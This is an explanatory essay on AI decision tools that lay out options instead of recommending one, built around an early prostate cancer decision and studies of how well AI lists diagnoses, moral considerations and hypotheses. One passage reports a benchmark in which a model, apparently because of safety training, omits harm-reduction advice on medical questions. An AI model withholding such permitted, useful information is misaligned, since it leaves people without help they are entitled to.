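# AI decision support that lays out a choice without recommending one

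## What it means to help with a decision without answering it

Decision support tools are computer systems that help people make decisions, such as which disease a patient has or which treatment to choose. Most AI tools of this kind take in the facts of a case, work out which option scores best, and show that option to a person, who can follow it or not. An AI assistant can also help by setting out the options, showing where the person's goals conflict, and pointing to the facts the choice depends on, without recommending an option.

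The argument for laying out a choice without recommending an option is partly about safety. AI systems make mistakes, and people often follow their mistaken advice. An assistant that gives no advice avoids this problem, although what it leaves out may still mislead. Whether the safety benefit justifies withholding a recommendation depends on several claims, which are easier to tell apart using one real decision as an example.

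### A man with early prostate cancer

A 62-year-old man has a cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate. He can have surgery to remove the gland, radiotherapy to destroy the tumour, or regular tests with no treatment unless the cancer grows. Doctors call the third option active monitoring or active surveillance.

A British trial called ProtecT compared all three by randomly assigning 1,643 men to them. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and spread of the disease after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, reported the side effects the men described.

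| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for leaking urine (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Leaked faeces (by year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Chance alone could explain the differences in deaths. By the end of the follow-up, 61% of the men assigned to monitoring had had surgery or radiotherapy. In the early years, they often chose treatment without any sign that the cancer had grown, which Hamdy and colleagues attributed to anxiety in the patient or the doctor.

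Each treatment is an *option*. A *tension* is a conflict between goals, where an option that is better for one is worse for another. For example, compared with monitoring, surgery halves the risk that the cancer spreads but roughly doubles the share of men who wear pads. A *crux* is a fact or value judgement that would change the choice if it came out differently. The grade of the tumour is a factual crux. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, sorts these cancers into five risk groups by how abnormal the cells look, how far the tumour has grown, and the blood level of a protein called PSA. According to a summary by the charity Prostate Cancer UK, NICE advises doctors to offer surveillance to men in group 1, a choice of all three treatments in group 2, and surgery or radiotherapy first in group 3. It advises against offering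 surveillance in groups 4 and 5. If a second biopsy moved this man from group 2 to group 4, his doctors should therefore no longer offer him surveillance.

Age may be another crux. Among men aged 65 or over, 5.9% of those on monitoring died of the cancer, compared with about 3% in each of the other groups, and younger men showed no such gap. This difference is based on only 24 deaths, and Hamdy and colleagues advise caution. Other cruxes are about values, such as how much sexual function he would give up to halve the risk of spread.

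*Decomposition* means breaking a decision into its options, considerations, conflicts and open questions. A *frame* is the set of options, considerations and questions through which someone then sees the decision. A frame can be wrong because it omits an option. The ProtecT frame has three options, but the online decision aid described in BiotechHunter's *BeSpoke Decision Support for Patients With Newly Diagnosed Localised Prostate Cancer* has a fourth, focal therapy, which treats only the part of the gland that holds the tumour. A frame can also rest on old figures. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of care for low-risk disease, points out that monitoring in ProtecT relied mainly on PSA tests and lacked today's MRI scans, so its results do not apply directly to a low-risk man starting surveillance now.

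A less obvious fault is giving someone information that is true but incomplete, or that covers too short a period for them. In the physician Glyn Elwyn's story *Claude, I have low-risk prostate cancer* (2026), a family doctor gives Howard, a retired accountant of 72, a printed one-page comparison of the three treatments, which shows no difference in survival at five years. Howard photographs the page and asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether it is accurate. Claude confirms the survival figure, but adds that the page omits how often the side effects happen and that a fit man of 72 would do better to look ten years ahead.

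A *verdict* is a statement of which option is best, or of which hypothesis is true. A *recommendation* is a verdict offered as advice.

### The same question in two modes

Suppose the man of 62 is in risk group 2 and asks an assistant what he should do. In *recommendation mode* the assistant gives a verdict, with or without reasons. It might write:

> Active surveillance is the best choice for you. In a large trial, men who were monitored were about as likely to survive the cancer for 15 years as men who had surgery, and fewer of them leaked urine or had trouble with erections. If your tests change, you can still have treatment.

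In *framing mode* the assistant gives a decomposition and no verdict:

> The three standard treatments are monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy, and focal therapy may be a fourth. About 97 men in 100 survive the cancer for 15 years with any of the standard three. Surgery and radiotherapy each cut the chance that it spreads from about 9 in 100 to about 5 in 100. Surgery leaves about one man in five wearing pads, and radiotherapy doubles the risk of bowel leakage. Six in ten men who start on monitoring have surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. Has an MRI scan confirmed the grade of your tumour? Could you live with an untreated cancer? How much would losing your erections some years sooner matter to you?

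The facts stated in the recommendation are all defensible, but it leaves out the figure for spread, which is the main reason a man might want surgery. A longer recommendation could include that figure, and a careless decomposition could omit it, so the modes differ in whether the assistant chooses an option, not in how much it tells him.

### From bare facts to action

Help with a decision can range from a table of figures to a booked operation. The several steps in between differ in how much of the weighing someone else has done before the person deciding sees the result.

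| Step | What the man gets |
|---|---|
| Facts only | Figures for survival, spread and side effects |
| Questions | "Could you live with a cancer that nobody has treated?" |
| Unranked options | The treatments open to him, in alphabetical order |
| Evidence for and against each option | For surgery: less risk of spread. Against it: pads, loss of erections |
| Ranked options | Surveillance, then radiotherapy, then surgery |
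| Options to avoid | "Do not have surgery" |
| A recommendation | "Choose surveillance" |
| An action taken | The assistant books his next PSA test and cancels the surgeon |

Framing mode covers the steps down to evidence for and against each option. Recommendation mode begins with the ranked list.

Official advice on this cancer falls at several of these levels. For men in groups 1 to 3, NICE gives doctors a box of figures to discuss with patients that is close to facts only. After ten years, 98 in 100 patients offered surveillance had not died of the cancer, compared with 99 in 100 for surgery and for radiotherapy. The box also covers bladder, bowel and sexual function, with no conclusion. In May 2019, according to NICE's *Update information*, surveillance became an equal choice alongside surgery and radiotherapy for low-risk men. Under a later amendment, doctors should offer those men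 surveillance, which is a recommendation. For groups 4 and 5, NICE names an option to avoid, using the words "do not offer".

The order is only rough. Ruling out one treatment of twenty tells a person less than a full ranking does, while ruling out two of three effectively recommends the third. Facts alone can also influence a choice. UCSF's *For Early Prostate Cancer 'Active Surveillance' Is Now #1 Choice* (2026) reports that the use of surveillance has tripled to quadrupled in 20 years. A man who finds that fact at the top of his list may well take it as a hint to choose surveillance.

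### Hard cases at the boundary

A workable test is that an output gives a verdict if a reader could tell from it which option to take without adding any judgement of their own. Most outputs are easy to classify this way, but a few need more care.

The order of a ranked list depends on the outcome used to rank it. Ranked by deaths from prostate cancer, fewest first, the treatments in the ProtecT trial are surgery, radiotherapy, monitoring. Ranked by erectile function at seven years, best first, the order is monitoring, radiotherapy, surgery, and by use of incontinence pads, lowest first, it is radiotherapy, monitoring, surgery. A man who sees all three lists still has to decide which outcome matters most to him. With a single overall ranking, someone else has already made that decision for him, so the ranking is a recommendation even if its heading is "options to consider".

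Clinical decision support software that shows only one option has been a legal problem in the United States. A 2016 law excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The agency used to hold that software had to produce a list of options to qualify. The law firm Frier Levitt notes the common complaint that this made developers add artificial choices to tools where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. Critics of the agency's 2022 guidance included the chairman of the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2026 the agency partly gave way and said it would not enforce the device rules against software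 that shows a single option when only that option is "clinically appropriate". FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) stresses that software with a single output still fails the legal criterion, and that the agency is choosing not to regulate it.

A list with only one option seems to be a recommendation, though sometimes a harmless one, and padding it with options nobody should take would make it worse. The reason the list is short matters. If a patient could not survive an anaesthetic, surgery is ruled out as a matter of fact. But if someone left surgery off the list because they thought the side effects weren't worth accepting at his age, they have made that judgement for him and hidden it.

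Some systems attach a number to each piece of evidence. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called weight of evidence. Imagine an assistant that gives surgery +2 for spread, −2 for urine leakage and −2 for erections, and gives monitoring −2, +1 and +2. It doesn't recommend either option, but anyone can add up the scores and see that monitoring comes out ahead, at +1 against −2. With a diagnosis, adding up may be sound, since all the evidence bears on one question of fact, and the total is then an unstated verdict. Adding up is more suspect with a treatment, because putting the spread of cancer and the loss of erections on one scale means that somebody has already decided how much each matters relative to the other, and the man was supposed to decide that.

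### Counting mistakes

*Over-reliance* means accepting the tool's answer when it is wrong. Suppose a tool labels 100 skin lesions as benign or malignant and gets 80 right. If a doctor accepts 15 of the 20 wrong labels, her over-reliance is 75%. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the tool's answer when it is right. If she also overrules 8 of the 80 correct labels, her under-reliance is 10%. Since there are only two labels, she gets 72 + 5 = 77 lesions right, fewer than the tool's 80. If she trusted every label less, she would over-rely less and under-rely more, which could easily lower her score further because the tool is usually right. In framing mode the doctor sees no label, so to measure either rate an experimenter has to compare her choices with the answers the tool would have given.

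Yes-or-no answers also don't show how sure a person was. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if it was true and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. Suppose a doctor gives three lesions a 90%, a 60% and a 20% chance of being malignant, and only the first is. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the mean is about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and being certain and correct every time would score 0.

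All of these measures need a right answer. A biopsy provides one for a skin lesion, but nothing provides one for the 62-year-old man's choice. To judge whether he chose well, researchers have to ask whether he understood the figures, whether his choice fits what he said he cared about, or whether he regrets it later.

### Miller's case for evaluative AI

The best-known proposal for tools that hold back their answer comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

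Miller argues that nearly all AI decision tools recommend an answer, and that adding explanations has not changed this. An explanation that supports a recommendation may include reasons to choose A over B, but not the best case for B or a comparison of B with C. According to Miller, people find it hard to judge how far to trust each recommendation, so they ignore good ones and accept bad ones, and they tend to fixate on an answer once they have seen it. They also lose control over which options they examine. In several experiments that Miller cites, explanations did little to help, largely because people did not engage with them.

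*Evaluative AI* proposes a system that gives evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of a recommendation. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from a photograph. The tool highlights the three likely conditions out of seven possible ones, and the doctor picks one to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then try another condition. By the test above, the highlighting is a partial verdict, since it steers the doctor away from four conditions. Miller presents it as a benefit because it cuts the list to a manageable size, and because showing several likely conditions could keep the doctor from fixating on one.

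The argument for this design draws on research into how experts think. Miller, following the psychologist Gary Klein, says that people reach a few likely explanations by intuition and then check them one at a time, and that good decision makers look for evidence against an explanation as well as for it. A study of trainee anaesthetists offers some support. Trainees who fixated on a first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then tried to disprove it. A tool that supplies evidence against a doctor's own idea should suit doctors who work this way.

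Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Bluster may be good enough for low-stakes or hurried decisions. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and Prudence makes people do more work. In one experiment Miller discusses, designs that forced people to think before they saw the AI's answer slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs least. That finding is in some tension with the show of hands against Bluster.

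Miller lists six things a good tool should help with: options, possible outcomes, how likely each outcome is, what each would mean to the people affected, trade-offs, and understanding the tool itself. By Miller's own scoring, evaluative AI helps with all but what outcomes mean to people, which is most of the difficulty in the 62-year-old man's prostate decision. The proposal has since shifted a little. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe a system that presents the competing hypotheses itself. They want to build it on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing arguments so that a computer can work with them.

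### The safety argument in four premises

Miller's concern is mainly with better decisions. The claim that framing mode is *safer* needs somewhat more, and it can be set out as four premises:

1. AI is right about the frame more often than about the verdict.
2. People correct a faulty frame more easily than a faulty recommendation.
3. People who get only a frame decide at least as well as people who get a recommendation.
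4. The final weighing belongs to the person.

To show that AI does better on frames, a study would have to test the same system on the same cases and score both its frames and its answers. For diagnoses, it can compare how often the system's single answer is right with the *hit rate* of its list, the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. But a list that includes the system's top answer can never score lower than that answer alone, and a list of all seven skin conditions always contains the right one. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the length of the list or penalize extra entries. The rest of the frame is harder to score, because someone must first decide which tensions and cruxes a good layout would contain. Experts might not even agree on whether it should include focal therapy.

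Researchers could plant errors to test whether people correct frames more easily than recommendations. They could give some participants a wrong recommendation and others a layout with an equally serious flaw, such as a missing option or a false figure, and count how many in each group correct it. Omissions deserve the most attention because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Howard could see that his table was missing numbers, but he had not thought to ask whether five years was long enough.

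The natural way to compare the quality of decisions is a randomised trial that uses the same AI in both modes and, ideally, includes a third group without any AI. "At least as well" is a demanding standard because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* makes the same point about ProtecT, where similar death rates do not show that the treatments are equivalent on every outcome. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they could tolerate, and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one. They would also need the AI to be wrong about as often as it is in real use. Withholding an answer probably helps most when the answer is bad and does the most harm when it is good, so the choice of cases alone could make a trial favour either mode.

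The premise about who should do the final weighing is a moral one. No trial can establish it, though facts can strengthen or weaken it. Some professions already follow it. Intelligence analysts, for example, by custom do not recommend policy. The premise is most convincing where two well-informed people with the same test results could sensibly choose differently. Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for when a side effect counts as clinically relevant, so that patients and their doctors could judge that for themselves. The premise is less convincing for diagnosing a skin lesion, because which disease it is does not depend on anyone's preferences. There the case for leaving the decision to the doctor rests on her accountability and on information she has that the system lacks. It would also help to know how many people want to do the final weighing themselves. Near the end of Elwyn's story,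 Howard asks the surgeon what he would do himself, and the surgeon replies by reminding Howard of the side effects he has said he wants to avoid, which comes fairly close to an answer.

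## Whether AI is better at listing possibilities than at choosing among them

Suppose a 28-year-old woman with appendicitis comes to a clinic with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. An assistant that lists appendicitis, a kidney stone and a bowel infection has included the right answer but left out ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if the doctor misses it. A list of forty conditions may leave out nothing and still be useless. Neither list helps much unless it points the doctor to a pregnancy test, which could change what the doctor does next.

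So the premise that AI is right about the frame more often than about the verdict could mean any of four things:

- The list contains the right answer.
- The list is complete, so it omits nothing a competent person would want to consider.
- The list holds nothing false and nothing idle, meaning true but irrelevant to the choice.
- The list picks out the real cruxes.

A list that includes the AI's top answer will contain the right answer at least as often as the top answer is right, so finding that it does so more often proves very little. The safety argument also requires the list to be complete and relevant, and to identify the points the choice really depends on, because a person who gets no recommendation has only the list to work from.

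### Lists of diagnoses

Even a list of ten possibilities can miss the right answer most of the time. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) gave seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the signs and symptoms of 5,213 patients already diagnosed with genetic diseases, and each model returned a ranked list of possible diseases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, put the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, in its top three in 31.2% and in its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser, an older kind of program that searches for diseases with similar symptoms, scored 35.5%, 46.3% and 58.5%, so its first answer was right almost as often as o1-preview's top ten included the right disease.

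The test may have favored Exomiser, since the Monarch Initiative built both Exomiser and the disease dictionary the researchers used for marking. Newer language models would probably score higher. Still, nine extra entries added 23 points to Exomiser's score and only 13 to o1-preview's, so how much a list helps depends heavily on which system writes it.

A larger comparison of tasks seems to show the opposite, that AI is better at choosing among possibilities than at listing them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions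 that could explain the symptoms), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, plus some miscellaneous questions. Every model worked through every case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer key.

Models did worst on the differential diagnosis, often failing more than 80% of those questions, and failed least often on the final diagnosis. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them.

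The marking explains much of the gap. A response passed only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one, which is far harder when several options are correct. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). It fails the other 80% even though its lists are mostly good.

A regression in the same paper uses a score that must be more lenient, since the models averaged 81% to 90% on it overall. Accuracy was 0.08 lower for differential diagnoses than for questions about which tests to order, and 0.13 higher for final diagnoses. The models therefore scored 21 percentage points higher on final diagnoses than on differential diagnoses. Judging by the failure rates, the gap would be 70 points or more.

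Some of those 21 points probably come from the order of the questions. By the time a model had to name the disease, it had seen examination findings and laboratory results that it lacked when it wrote the list, and it received them even if its list was wrong. A fair test would ask for a list and a single best answer at the same moment. Rao and colleagues also left reasoning settings and web search off, to compare the base models. They tested no doctors, so the contrast with how doctors think is not one of their findings. Complete lists with no wrong entries were rare, and the study doesn't support the premise that AI is better at listing than at choosing, but it also gives little reason to believe that AI is worse at listing.

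Physicians who judged AI lists as a whole rated them much more favorably. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a tool built on GPT-4o at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. The clinician wrote up the visit and could then ask the tool for comments. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and rated the tool's differential diagnosis as strong in 83%, partial in 15%, and seriously flawed or irrelevant in under 2%. A response could earn the top rating just by rightly agreeing with the clinician's own list, so the 83% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o could write a strong list unaided. Many of the patients' complaints, such as coughs and stomach trouble, were also more ordinary than genetic diseases.

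The case of the 28-year-old woman comes from this study. It was among the serious failures because the tool's response did not mention a pregnancy test. Across all the visits, the physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses. In 37 of them the tool had omitted a critical diagnosis, and in 17 it had given a wrong one. The clinicians' own notes, written before they saw the tool's comments, omitted a critical diagnosis in 230 visits. The tool had an advantage in this comparison because it could build on those notes, but the result suggests that an AI list can be useful as an addition to a list a person has already made.

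### What the lists leave out

It takes two measures to tell missing entries from bad ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines them for lists of viewpoints, but they work for any list:

> Coverage = entries on both the AI's list and the reference list ÷ entries on the reference list
>
> Validity = entries on both lists ÷ entries on the AI's list

Suppose experts agree that eight entries belong on a list, and an AI writes ten, six of which are among the eight. Its coverage, which computer scientists call recall, is 75%, and its validity, which they call precision, is 60%. If it adds twenty guesses that happen to include the missing two, coverage rises to 100% and validity falls to 27%. Measuring only coverage therefore rewards padding the list with guesses.

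Recent evidence on medical advice suggests that AI's main problem is leaving out actions it should include. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much harm could follow from taking or omitting each one. In results from May and June 2026, 20 language models and four medical search tools made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision.

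Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. The automatic marker often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were advice to the patient or follow-up visits, which a doctor might not expect a specialist's reply to cover. The test could also miss omissions, because Wu and colleagues got their possible actions by querying eight language models, and an action that none of the eight proposed may not be on the checklist.

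The systems in this test wrote treatment plans. A system that listed options without recommending any might omit less, but its omissions would matter more, because a reader can dispute a wrong recommendation but can't consider an option that isn't listed.

Doctors and AI also tend to omit different things. In a trial within the same study, GPT-5.4 suggested appropriate actions that the doctors using it left out of their plans, and the doctors included some that it had missed. If the doctors had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. Pairing models from different companies also caught more errors than having one company's models check their own work.

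Some omissions seem to come from safety training more than from gaps in medical knowledge. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm an answer could do by leaving something out, from 0 to 4. On two questions about harm reduction, which means making a risky practice less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and 2.4 over five runs, while Anthropic's Opus scored 0 on both. GPT-5.2 mostly scored 0 or 1 on another group of medical questions. A model's record on ordinary medical questions may therefore be a poor guide to how complete its lists are on sensitive ones.

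### Moral considerations

Few tests score listing and weighing on the same cases. *MoReBench* (2025) comes close. Its 1,000 moral dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising dinner to whether a research AI should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. Some criteria cover whether a model identifies a particular consideration, and others cover whether it explains how the considerations relate to each other and makes reasonable trade-offs between them.

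The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored the working notes the models produced before their final answers. On average the models met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for weighing them, and all 14 did better at identifying. Of these tests, this one supports the premise most directly, though the gap is only about five percentage points and the criteria for weighing don't measure whether the model reached the right verdict. There may not be a right verdict, since experts who argued for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas scored about the same on the criteria.

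An answer to a dilemma isn't meant to list every consideration, so missing nearly half of them may be less bad than it sounds. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the models knew more than their answers contained. They gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to list the criteria for a dilemma. For each of 100 cases, an AI judge then checked how much of the philosophers' list appeared in the model's.

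| Model | Share of philosophers' points in a list | Share in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The same model raises far more considerations when asked for a list than when asked for an analysis. This is a good argument for framing mode, because a person who asks only for an answer may never see ones the model could easily have supplied.

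The bottom rows of the table are a reason for caution. Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are very small models, yet one of them did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either moral considerations are easy to list, or the judge accepted vague matches. A score of 89% doesn't mean much if the test barely separates the strongest models from the weakest.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared on only one side. They used the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' lists seemed to have the most points of their own. For these dilemmas, the lists from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lists lacked, and the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or taking practical steps. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of these may not be moral considerations.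 The philosophers more often added particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career or to an institution. Those consequences would be more useful to a nurse deciding whether to report a colleague than a reminder to be balanced.

Answer length complicates all such scores. *MoReBench* notes that on HealthBench, OpenAI's checklist-based test of health answers, wordier models tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. To counter this, *MoReBench* adds a second score that shrinks as answers grow longer. On the plain score, the largest model did not rank first within any of the five model families, but on the corrected score it ranked first in four.

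### The range of reasonable views

On a political question, a complete list would cover every view that a reasonable person might hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two later tests of it. Overton-Bench uses human judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model's answers cover. PluralEval sorts the opinions in real online discussions into clusters and checks which clusters a model's answers express.

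*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between scores for Overton coverage and political neutrality, meaning that neutral answers tend to cover fewer views. An assistant that makes no recommendation could therefore sound fair and still leave out the position its user holds.

AI models omit some political positions more than others. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian views of the left or right, or for views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. They readily argued for strongly left-wing liberal views. Meta's Llama models improved from version 2 to version 4, but even the best covered only about half of the political space.

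Whether these gaps are faults depends on who decides which views are reasonable. Many people would accept an assistant leaving out the case for authoritarian rule, but leaving out free-market liberalism, which has governed several countries, is harder to defend. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that every coverage score depends on who proposed the reference views and who judged them defensible. Medical lists have a milder version of this problem, such as the disagreement over whether focal therapy belongs among the treatments for early prostate cancer.

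### Hypotheses from incomplete evidence

Investigators often have to list possible explanations before anyone knows the answer. *Before the Action*, a July 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, tested 15 models on this task. It drew on 988 finished documents, including scientific papers, company accounts, server failure reports and official accident investigations. AI agents removed the conclusions and left the facts. The models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, each with evidence or a way to test it. For example, given a burst of server errors and some fragmentary logs, a model might propose that memory was leaking or that two processes were blocking each other.

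An AI judge compared the submissions in pairs, along with a reference set of hypotheses that AI agents had extracted from the original documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each won about 71% of their comparisons, and the reference set won 58%. Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in almost the same order, though they agreed with the AI judge much less in biomedicine.

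These results don't establish that the models list hypotheses better than experts do. When the judge scored each submission out of five instead of comparing pairs, the reference set came first, with 4.85 against 4.73 for the best model. The reference set also comes from finished reports, which leave out most of the ideas that investigators considered and dropped, so it isn't what an expert would write if asked for a list. Of the 988 cases, 625 asked for a single main conjecture. In the three fields that called for several hypotheses, the top three models all beat the reference set on company accounts and server failures, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on accident investigations. The judge rewarded hypotheses that were distinct and well grounded in the facts, and a list can meet those criteria without including the true cause.

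Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a menu of 12 *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures that intelligence analysts use to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. One was *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix. A model could pick several and apply them in sequence. With the menu, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. About 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Weak models were no more likely to gain than strong ones.

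One reason for the losses may be what Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. In the researchers' logs, some models explored several plausible explanations in their intermediate work, then dropped most of them from the final list without being asked to choose. This is a problem for framing mode in general, because making a list short enough to read requires choosing what to include.

### Finding the crux

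The hardest part of a frame to get right may be the trade-off that the decision depends on. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI agents could find it. In one example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would happily accept 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. The traveller doesn't mention this, and may not know it before seeing the options. The decision depends on how much quality the traveller would give up for a lower price.

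The simulated travellers had hidden preferences that determined which plans they would accept. An agent could ask questions or show sample plans, up to ten in total, and then had to rewrite the traveller's request. A separate planning program used the new request to choose a trip. The planner found an acceptable trip in 12% of 88 cases with the original request, and in 55% with the one correct trade-off added.

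The 14 agent systems, running on models such as Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, mostly failed to find that trade-off. No system included a meaningful trade-off in more than 39% of its rewritten requests. At best, their requests allowed 32% of the plans the traveller would have accepted, weighted by how clearly acceptable each plan was. The request with the correct trade-off allowed 54%. In a shopping version of the test, the best system reached 13%, compared with 53% for the correct request.

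The agents spent most of their effort asking about preferences and checking plans themselves, and seldom showed the traveller a plan. When Zhang and colleagues made Gemini 3.6 Flash show plans that did not meet the original request, it scored 15.0 on a measure combining coverage and validity, compared with 5.3 when it could only ask questions. When told to look for trade-offs, it still ended with a meaningful one in only 28 of the 88 cases.

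Real people may be less consistent than these simulated travellers, and each case had only one planted trade-off. But the simulated choices were realistic. When 20 people judged 12 of the scenarios, a majority sided with the simulated traveller in 11, and the group split evenly on the other.

A prostate cancer decision has three or four options, compared with thousands of possible trips, so its tensions are easier to find. But preferences are still hard to state in the abstract. The 62-year-old man may not know how much losing his erections some years sooner would matter to him. He may find it easier to compare two concrete futures, one with a 9 in 100 chance that the cancer spreads, and one with a 5 in 100 chance that it spreads and a 20 in 100 chance that he wears pads.

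## How good an option list must be to beat a single answer

A doctor who gets a list of possible diagnoses may pick the wrong one even when the right one is there, while a doctor who gets a single answer may accept it when it is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows which kind of help leads to more correct decisions.

### Two formulas

With a recommendation, the final decision can be right in two ways. Either the AI's answer is right and the person keeps it, or the answer is wrong and the person replaces it with the right one. Let *a* be the chance that the AI's answer is right, *k* the chance that the person keeps a right answer, and *c* the chance that the person corrects a wrong one. Then:

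> Accuracy with a recommendation = a × k + (1 − a) × c

With a list, the person either picks the right item when it is there or thinks of it when it is missing. Let *h* be the hit rate of the list, *s* the chance of picking the right item when the list contains it, and *e* the chance of finding the right answer when the list omits it:

> Accuracy with a list = h × s + (1 − h) × e

Suppose an AI gives a single diagnosis that is right 70% of the time, and doctors keep 90% of its right answers and correct 25% of its wrong ones. They are then right in 63 + 7.5 = 70.5 cases out of 100. Now suppose the AI gives a list that contains the right diagnosis 92% of the time. Doctors pick the right item from 75% of those lists, and find the diagnosis themselves in 10% of the cases where it is missing. They are then right in 69 + 0.8 = 69.8 cases out of 100. Doctors do slightly worse with the list, even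 though it includes the right diagnosis 22 percentage points more often than the single answer is right.

Setting the two formulas equal gives the value of *s* at which the list breaks even:

> Break-even s = [a × k + (1 − a) × c − (1 − h) × e] ÷ h

Here that is (0.705 − 0.008) ÷ 0.92, or about 76%.

A list has an advantage over a single recommendation in the 22 cases out of 100 where the right diagnosis is on the list but isn't the AI's first choice. A doctor with the list only has to recognise the diagnosis, rather than think of it unprompted after seeing a wrong recommendation. In the 70 cases where the AI's first choice was right, the list could do harm, because a doctor may choose one of the wrong alternatives shown with it.

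The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If doctors corrected only 10% of wrong recommendations, they would be right in 66 cases out of 100, and the list would break even at 71%. So the worse people are at catching bad advice, the stronger the case for a list. Making the list longer does not always help. If extra items raised the hit rate from 92% to 96% but lowered *s* from 75% to below about 72%, the list would do worse than before.

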